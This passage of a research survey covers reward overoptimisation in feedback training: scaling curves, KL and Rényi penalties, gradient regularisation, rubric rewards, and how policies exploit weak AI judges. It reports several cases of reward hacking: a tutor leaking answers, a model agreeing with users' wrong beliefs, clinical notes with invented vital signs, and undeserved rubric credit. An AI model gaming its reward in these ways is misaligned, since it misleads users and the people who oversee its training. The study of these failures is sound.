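Tracing the whole curve with human judgments is too expensive, because every point needs many labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, treating its scores as the "gold" standard. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

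They did this with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly, from 5.9 for 1,000 answers to 10 for 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the original model's gold score to 0. These curves fit the results:

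best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

Here a reflects how much optimisation helps at first and b how quickly the benefit wears off. Both a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and reinforcement learning at d = exp(a/b − 1). Best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning when it reaches about 7.4 times.

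For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers per prompt. Best-of-n is therefore hard to overoptimise that far, because it would require sampling so many answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

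Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curves, not by deriving them from theory. The one for reinforcement learning cannot hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is some evidence that a more capable model does not always exploit a proxy more, but it comes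 from only two sizes of a 2020 model family.

At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no better gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, so no single KL value is a safe limit for every method.

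The gold model is itself a proxy. For the test riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and an answer about potholes, selected by best-of-30,000, at 0.55. The experiment therefore measures how far the policy departs from what a larger reward model scores highly. It cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy or learned from human raters, so real quality may begin to fall before the gold score does.

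### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. A scaling law from September 2026 supplies one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, conclude that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence that the designer allows.

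The data limit comes from a selection problem. If the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N random answers is about σ√(2 log N) better than average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so no method can use them to do better, on average, than picking the best of those 2M. A similar argument limits what a policy can gain from a budget of K. The full version also accounts for only some of the compared answers being relevant to a new prompt.

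The gain that the data allow grows very slowly, in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. Doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The KL budget should grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

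To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. However, plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to tell which fits that proxy better. The larger proxies favoured √log M when the labels were noise-free. The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is therefore good, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. The researchers also tested an idealised form of KL-penalised training that reweights a fixed pool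 of answers. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

The new law agrees with the older curves at small distances. When d is small, d(a − b × d) is close to a × d, so the gold score rises with the square root of the KL divergence in both. At larger distances, Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, whereas the new law levels off because it describes the best result anyone could achieve with M comparisons.

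The proof also helps to explain the downturn. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. With that proxy, any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true value, so raising one cannot lower the other. Limited data alone would therefore stall progress. Quality can fall only if the proxy scores some answers higher than the comparisons justify, as ordinary reward models do when they extrapolate.

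### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formula that shows when this works. For any positive number λ,

policy's average error ≤ (KL + log A) / λ

where the error is the gap between an answer's proxy reward and its true value, and A is the average of exp(λ × error) over the reference model's answers. In the three-answer example at β = 0.7, with λ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.18 and the actual average error is 0.12. The limit is useful here because A is small. If enormous errors are not rare enough, A is infinite for every λ and the formula guarantees nothing.

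Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. To see why a KL limit fails against them, suppose first that the chance of a score above s falls as exp(−s²/2), about as fast as for a bell curve. Moving a small share of the policy's probability to those answers adds at most about s²/2 in KL divergence per unit of probability moved. Under a KL limit of 1, the policy can give answers scoring 10 about 2% of the time, which adds 0.2 to its average score. It can give answers scoring 100 only 0.02% of the time, which adds 0.02, so it gains less from the more extreme scores.

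Now suppose the chance falls only as exp(−√s). The same budget lets the policy give answers scoring 10,000 about 1% of the time, which adds 100 to the average. It could instead give answers scoring 1,000,000 about 0.1% of the time, which adds 1,000. The average can rise without limit while the policy changes fewer and fewer of its answers. If those scores are errors, the true value hardly improves.

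In 2024, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso described a form of overoptimisation they called "catastrophic Goodhart". *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates their result that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, some policy within any KL limit, however strict, has an arbitrarily high average reward. Real reward models give finite scores to a finite set of texts, so the average reward cannot rise without limit in practice, but a few extreme scores can still dominate training.

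Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence. For an order α greater than 1, it is

log(sum over answers of policy^α / reference^(α − 1)) / (α − 1)

which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders punish large increases in an answer's probability much more severely. The policy that gives million-point answers 0.1% of the time has a KL divergence of at most 1, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 986. The researchers prove that a Rényi limit caps the rise in average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The cap applies to the proxy reward, so it prevents runaway scores without guaranteeing that answers improve.

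The Rényi limit also changes which answers gain probability. Under a KL penalty, an answer's weight grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Under a Rényi limit of order 2, it grows in proportion to how far its proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get no probability. In the three-answer example, a limit of 1.0 gives the good answer 93% of the probability and the false one 7%, for a true value of 0.93, while the true value under the KL penalty never exceeded 0.74. But a limit of 4.6 or more puts all the probability on the false answer, so the designer still has to choose the limit well.

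The experiments support the theory under artificial conditions. Zhang and colleagues observed that common reward models do not appear heavy-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising proxy scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept the ranking of the answers but greatly exaggerated the extremes. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. A second test, in which a policy searched for nonsense text that a reward model would overrate, gave similar results. However, all the penalties had the same weight, and Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

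### Stopping early and distrusting the proxy

The simplest remedy is to stop training when true quality peaks. This requires a second measure of quality, which AdLlama's developers had, because the proxy reward doesn't show when the peak has passed. In principle, a designer could predict the peak using Gao and colleagues' curves, but fitting a and b requires the true scores that the designer lacks. Early stopping also cannot raise the peak. In the three-answer example, it reaches a score of 0.74, whereas always giving the good answer would score 1.

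Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose a second model correctly scores the false answer at 0. Taking the lower of the two scores removes the error. Averaging them gives the false answer a score of 1, the same as the good answer, so the false answer stays rare. But if both models overrate the false answer, combining their scores does not remove the error, and models fitted to the same comparisons are likely to share mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which both found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles do not eliminate it.

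Distrusting the proxy too much can also do harm. Wang, Liu and Blanchet tested a method that trains the policy for the worst reward function within a set distance of the proxy. Its gold score peaked at 0.79, while ordinary PPO reached 1.20 and GRPO 1.27. One explanation is that planning for the worst case can discard the proxy's ranking of the answers, which is the useful part of the proxy. Their own method, which reached 1.43, minimises regret, meaning the gap between the policy and the best policy under the same possible reward function. In practice, this gives a bonus to high-scoring answers that the policy still rarely gives, so probability spreads over several strong candidates.

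### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward. If a tiny change to an answer, such as some odd formatting, makes its score jump, the score is probably wrong, because real quality rarely changes so abruptly. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. Gradient regularisation penalises the square of this length. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes it again.

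The models in the table have 1.5 billion parameters. The win rate is the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to a reference answer. The arithmetic test consists of school-level word problems.

| Test | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, learned reward model | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Arithmetic accuracy, AI judge as reward | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
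| Arithmetic accuracy, rule-based reward | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When an AI judge supplied the reward, training without a KL penalty destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic, and adding the penalty prevented this. With a rule-based reward, the penalty gave no benefit, and in a 0.5-billion-parameter model it cut accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. This is consistent with the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams' decision to drop the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. The win rates are weaker evidence than the arithmetic scores, because the same AI model supplied the preference labels and judged the results.

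Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not how far it moves in total. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no weaker fixed penalty could match them. Resets helped in three of four models. The path of training evidently matters as well as the policy's final distance from its starting point, which is a further reason to doubt that any fixed KL budget marks the limit of safe optimisation.

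Gradient regularisation can miss a general preference for long answers, because the reward rises gradually with length instead of peaking sharply. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour errors that cover a wide, flat region. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of separate words, and the largest model they trained had 3 billion parameters.

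### Labelling the answers that training will favour

None of these methods corrects the proxy itself. Correcting it takes true labels, and in the three-answer example, an expert is much more likely to find the false answer by checking the trained policy's answers than the reference model's. The reference model gives the false answer 1% of the time, so an expert who checks ten of its answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The policy trained at β = 0.25 gives it 54% of the time, so ten answers would almost certainly include it.

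The usual response is to collect fresh comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round. Refitting does not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random noise, and each round requires another batch of labels and another training run.

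Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, try to improve the choice of which answers to label. For each answer, they work out the highest probability it could reach after training on any corrected reward within a certain distance of the proxy reward. They then sample answers for labelling in proportion to these probabilities. In effect, they sample from a policy trained on the proxy reward but give extra weight to its less common answers. This helps when the proxy reward has several faults, because training on it concentrates on the worst fault and hides the others. The method assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance, which developers usually cannot check.

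In a controlled test, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the AI judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimisation raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%. With 256 labels chosen by the new method, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Finding every answer that needed a label took about 450 draws with the new method, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

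Dandapanthula and colleagues also trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Its AI judge rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. The researchers labelled eight notes and used them to revise the judge's instructions. When the eight came from the original model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%, and overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the new method chose the notes, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658, so the better labels prevented the damage but barely improved on the original model. A stronger AI model, not physicians, scored the notes for quality. The test therefore shows that well-chosen labels can bring a judge closer to the stronger model, but not that the stronger model is right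 about the notes.

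## What feedback training achieves on specialised tasks

Feedback training can produce large gains on specialised tasks, although overoptimisation can spoil them. The best evidence comes from tasks where people can judge quality but cannot define it, such as summarising a text, advising a patient or planning an experiment. A result is weaker evidence when the judge resembles the training reward, because the judge may share the reward's mistakes.

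### Summaries from human and AI feedback

Researchers used to score summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. A good summary that uses different words therefore gets a low score. In 2020, OpenAI researchers instead trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to train language models. People preferred the resulting summaries both to those from models trained on ROUGE and to the human-written reference summaries, so the models had learned aspects of quality that ROUGE doesn't measure. They also summarised news articles nearly as well as human writers, without any training on news.

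Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether a language model could compare summaries as well as people can. They trained one policy on human comparisons (RLHF) and another on comparisons by a larger model (RLAIF). The larger model's choice depended partly on which summary came first, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators then ranked summaries from both policies and from a model with supervised fine-tuning only. They preferred RLHF to the supervised model 73% of the time and RLAIF to the supervised model 71% of the time. When they compared RLHF with RLAIF, they chose each equally often. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

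People judged the summaries, so the AI-trained policy could not do well merely by matching its labelling model's preferences. Both feedback-trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, and the extra length may have swayed the evaluators, but both still outperformed that model after Lee and colleagues adjusted for length. On a different set of preference data, neither kind of feedback brought a meaningful improvement after the same adjustment.

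The labels did not have to be very accurate to improve a policy. A small labelling model matched human choices on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one, yet the policy trained on its labels beat the supervised model 68% of the time. AdLlama's policy also improved with a reward model that was right 57% of the time. Even so, Lee and colleagues regard labels from trained human experts as the standard for medicine and law, where a labelling model's biases could do serious harm.

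### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rater who prefers one long medical answer to another doesn't record which of their many differences decided the matter. A rubric makes the reasons explicit. It is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each of them. The score is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

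One question in a medical training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Three of the seven criteria in its rubric are:

- The answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents (weight 5).
- It shows the calculation step by step (weight 3).
- It explains what the patient's base deficit, a blood measurement, indicates (weight 2).

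If these three criteria were the whole rubric and the judge found only the first and third met, the score would be (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7.

An answer that showed the calculation and explained the blood measurement but recommended the wrong dose would still score 0.5, because a weighted sum lets minor merits make up for a serious error. If a designer considers any wrong dose unacceptable, the right dose has to be a condition for earning any reward.

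Partial credit also gives the policy more to learn from. If four answers to the question score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, GRPO gives the best one an advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41. A pass-or-fail check that required all three criteria would score all four answers zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them. A rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is a verifiable reward. Rubrics can also supplement program-based checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics answers whose final number is correct.

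Experts can write the criteria, but this is expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. The model may work from a reference answer or a published paper. In *OpenRubrics* (2026), the model compares an answer that raters preferred with one they rejected and writes down how they differ. In the bicarbonate example, OpenAI's GPT-4o took the dose of 150 from a reference answer. If that dose were wrong, training would reward the error even if the judge applied the rubric carefully.

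### Rubrics as Rewards in medicine and science

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with such scores. It used about 20,000 medical prompts, half of them about diagnosis, and about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored them, and GRPO used the scores to update the model.

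The researchers tried three ways of turning criteria into a reward:

- Explicit: the judge checks each criterion separately, and the formula combines the results. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a common mistake counts for 0.9. The bicarbonate answer that scored 0.7 would score 0.65 with these weights.
- Implicit: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.
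- Predefined: the judge checks the same four general criteria, such as correctness and concision, for every prompt.

They compared these with two methods that use no rubric. In one, the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 without further guidance. In the other, it is also given a reference answer.

The medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The best rubric method beat unguided ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so for a model that had answered 35% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, a 7% gain would mean about five more correct answers.

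The implicit method did best overall, and the predefined criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones. The implicit method makes a rubric less transparent because nobody can trace the judge's rating back to particular weights, but the weights may not matter much. In a separate test, removing the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, whereas keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

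Gunjal and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Unguided rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
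| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using a rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Part of the headline gain over unguided ratings therefore comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answers, which the unguided judge was not given. AI-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics. The 1.1-point difference means little, since what appears to be the same setup scored 37.2% in the test of weights.

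GPT-4o mini graded the HealthBench answers against criteria written by physicians, but it had also scored the policy's answers during training. If it tends to give higher scores for a confident tone, the policy could have learned that tone and scored higher on the test because of it. The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but more convincing, because the questions have known answers and the judge's biases hardly matter.

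Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in rubrics. In a promotional post, Scale also reports a legal test in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 51 cases improved from 71.79% to 79.49%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 76.92%. These percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct out of 39, although Scale puts the number of test cases at 41. The trained model's lead over GPT-4.1 is therefore about one case. Scale has also published less favourable results in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study of how policies game rubrics.

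Researchers outside these Scale studies have also found some support. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics. It also improved on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to the documents, including GPQA-Diamond. These test scores matter more than the rubric score because they depend on correct answers, not on the kind of judge that supplied the reward.

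### How far physicians agree on HealthBench

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each about whether one answer met one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The 77.5% agreement partly reflects chance, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. HealthBench's developers, evidently using a different measure, reported agreement of between 55% and 75%.

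Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians disagreed most often (30.0%) on whether an assistant should have asked for more information, and least often (19.2%) on whether it had expressed the right amount of uncertainty.

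Some of the disagreement could be avoidable. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Fuller test conversations might therefore reduce it, but only modestly, since these problems explained about 3% of the variation.

An average over thousands of judgments can still show that one model is better than another, because scattered disagreements largely cancel out. Disagreements that arise because physicians hold different views of good care do not, and an AI judge that consistently favours one view will train the policy to follow it.

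HealthBench found that GPT-4.1, as a judge, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This result may not hold for the judge Gunjal and colleagues used, GPT-4o mini, which is an older and smaller model.

### Research plans judged by experts

A study of research planning provides better evidence, because human experts who had no part in the training judged the result. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to propose a sound plan for a given research goal. Nobody can write a formula for a sound plan, and carrying out every proposal would be slow and expensive and, in medicine, could harm patients.

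The researchers used published papers as a source of expertise. A language model read each paper and extracted a goal, such as improving the instructions that AI models receive for using software tools. It also wrote criteria that any good plan must meet, and a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, selected the best ten. Some restated requirements in the goal, while others covered points it did not include. The machine-learning part of the training set contained 6,872 goals.

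A frozen copy of the original 30-billion-parameter model served as the judge. It could teach a policy that started with the same abilities because only the judge had the criteria, and checking whether a plan deals with a known difficulty is easier than foreseeing the difficulty. For each criterion, the judge also listed any of seven general faults it found in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness or needless cost. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Longer plans tend to meet more criteria, so Goel and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward of any plan over 750 words.

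The judge's scores rose throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that had helped prepare the training data but did not supply the reward, also scored the plans. After about 120 steps, its scores stopped keeping pace with the judge's because of overoptimisation. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have led the weaker judge to score them too highly. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100.

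*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes per pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of assessments. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. The trained model's plans scored 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original's, where 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The paper's ICML 2026 version adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of xAI's Grok-4-Thinking for 59.6% of goals.

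The experts also compared the plans on specific qualities:

| Quality | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The weak result for feasibility reflects a flaw in the reward. The training judge rated the plans as more efficient in cost and effort as training went on, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient. The policy learned to write plans that were thorough but more complicated than necessary, and the judge could recognise the thoroughness but not the needless complexity.

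Feedback also worked better than imitation here. The original 4-billion-parameter model met 12.0% of the criteria, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Training it to imitate reference plans lowered this to 3.4%, because the model copied their style, down to the same first word, but began to miss explicit requirements. Rubric training raised the figure to 29.7%, above the 24.1% for the reference plans. Those plans were vague summaries by another AI model, so imitating better examples might have worked better.

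For medical papers and other sciences, Goel and colleagues used three leading AI models to judge the plans. The models' assessments showed relative improvements of 12% to 22%. These models were stronger than the training judge but used the same kind of criteria and the same list of faults, so they could make the same mistakes. On machine-learning plans, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts', at 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts themselves judged only how promising the plans looked, and nobody carried the plans out to see whether the better-rated ones led to better research.

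### Tutors that must not give the answer away

A good tutor has two aims that can conflict. The pupil should be able to solve the problem afterwards, but the tutor should not simply reveal the solution. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to balance them. The tutor discussed mathematics problems with a simulated pupil, an 8-billion-parameter language model. After each conversation, the pupil attempted the problem several times, and the tutor received the reward

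share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if an AI judge objected, otherwise 0)

The judge checked whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether its help was suitable. It made each check twice, and any failed check triggered the penalty. The designer sets the penalty's size, λ.

Suppose a pupil solves the problem 90% of the time after being told the answer and 70% of the time after receiving only hints. With λ = 0, the tutor's reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.7 for hinting, so it learns to tell. With λ = 0.5, the reward for telling falls to 0.4, and hinting becomes the better strategy. In this example, any λ above 0.2 makes hinting better than telling.

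The table shows the results on 500 new problems. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the pupil solved a problem after the conversation.

| Tutor | Gain in problems solved | Conversations with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
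| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Rewarding only solved problems produced a tutor that gave away the answer in nine conversations out of ten. A tutor trained with a penalty of λ = 0.5 kept most of the gain and leaked answers less often than the untrained model. Larger penalties generally reduced both leaks and solved problems, but the tutor with λ = 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ = 1.0, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance. The researchers also tried withholding all credit for solved problems whenever the judge objected. With λ = 1.0, this gave a leak rate of 5.3% but a gain of only 12.6 points, worse than the ordinary penalty at λ = 1.5.

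The experiment shows that feedback can convey both aims at once, and that a designer can shift the balance between them by changing a single number. The right balance depends on what the designer wants from a tutor. LearnLM almost never leaked an answer, but its pupils gained little, so avoiding leaks is not enough to make a good tutor.

The tests of the tutor were only partly independent of its training. A model from a different family judged the leaks, but it followed the same instructions as the training judge. The pupil's solutions had known numerical answers, but the pupil was the same model the tutor had practised on. A separate test compared the tutor's replies with those of human teachers, using a reward model that had played no part in training. On guiding pupils step by step, it preferred the untrained model's replies to the teachers' in 37% of comparisons, and the replies of the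 tutor with λ = 1.25 in 57%.

No real pupils took part. The simulated pupil could still see the conversation when it solved each problem, so it could use a hint or copy a leaked answer without learning anything lasting. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning properly would take a later test of whether pupils can apply what they learned, and the result would arrive too late to be a convenient training reward.

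## How models exploit AI judges and gaps in rubrics

Training with a rubric works only if the judge applies the criteria correctly and the criteria cover what matters. Suppose a rubric requires a medical answer to recommend a blood test and explain why the patient needs it. If the judge gives full credit to an answer that recommends the test without explaining why, the judge has made an error that a better judge would avoid. If another answer does both but also invents a drug interaction, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can give it full marks unless the rubric includes a criterion that penalises invented facts.

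Mahmoud and colleagues studied judge errors and rubric gaps separately. In addition to the training judge, which supplied the reward, they had stronger models grade the trained policy's answers, once with the rubric and once without it. If the stronger models use the rubric and mark a criterion as unmet when the training judge marked it as met, the training judge has probably made an error. If they prefer the trained policy's answer when they have the rubric and the original model's answer when they don't, the rubric probably omits something.

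### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training. On the model's answers before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and in most of its errors it marked unmet criteria as met.

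The researchers compared the judge's verdicts every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. If only two panel models reject a criterion, the credit counts as deserved, so the researchers treat the rate as a lower bound.

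| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the policy's new credits were undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters did no better: their rates of undeserved credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The rate can rise because the policy is getting better at fooling the judge, or because it is running out of real improvements, so that undeserved credits make up more of what remains. Either way, further training adds less and less value.

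HealthBench scores differed between the judges in the same way. The original model scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, the score rose to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. By this measure, the weak judge's errors reduced the improvement but left the policy better than the original, so the run would not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

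The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, scoring agreement out of 100. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak judge was only four to six points behind on this fixed set of answers, but it gave about seven times as many undeserved credits in training, which favours the answers that trigger its errors.

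GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 undeserved credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted these diagnoses into three groups:

- Partly met criteria (36.0%): the judge accepts some of what a criterion requires as if it were all of it. For example, a criterion asks for at least three items, each with an explanation, and the judge credits an answer that only names several.
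- Unstated content (34.6%): the judge credits something that the answer implies or leaves out. For example, a criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the judge credits the recommendation alone.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the judge accepts a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the exact claim. One criterion requires the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge making this error might accept a remark that pregnancy affects the blood.

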